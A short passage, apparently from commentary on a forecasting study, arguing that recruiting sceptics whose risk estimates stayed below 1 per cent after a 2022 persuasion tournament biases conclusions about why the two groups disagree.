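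How the organisers chose the sceptics matters most for the deficit explanation. They recruited people whose estimates were still below 1 per cent in a 2022 tournament that rewarded others for persuading them, so anyone whom that debate had made much more worried would not have qualified. An economist or biologist who has never heard the argument might react quite differently.
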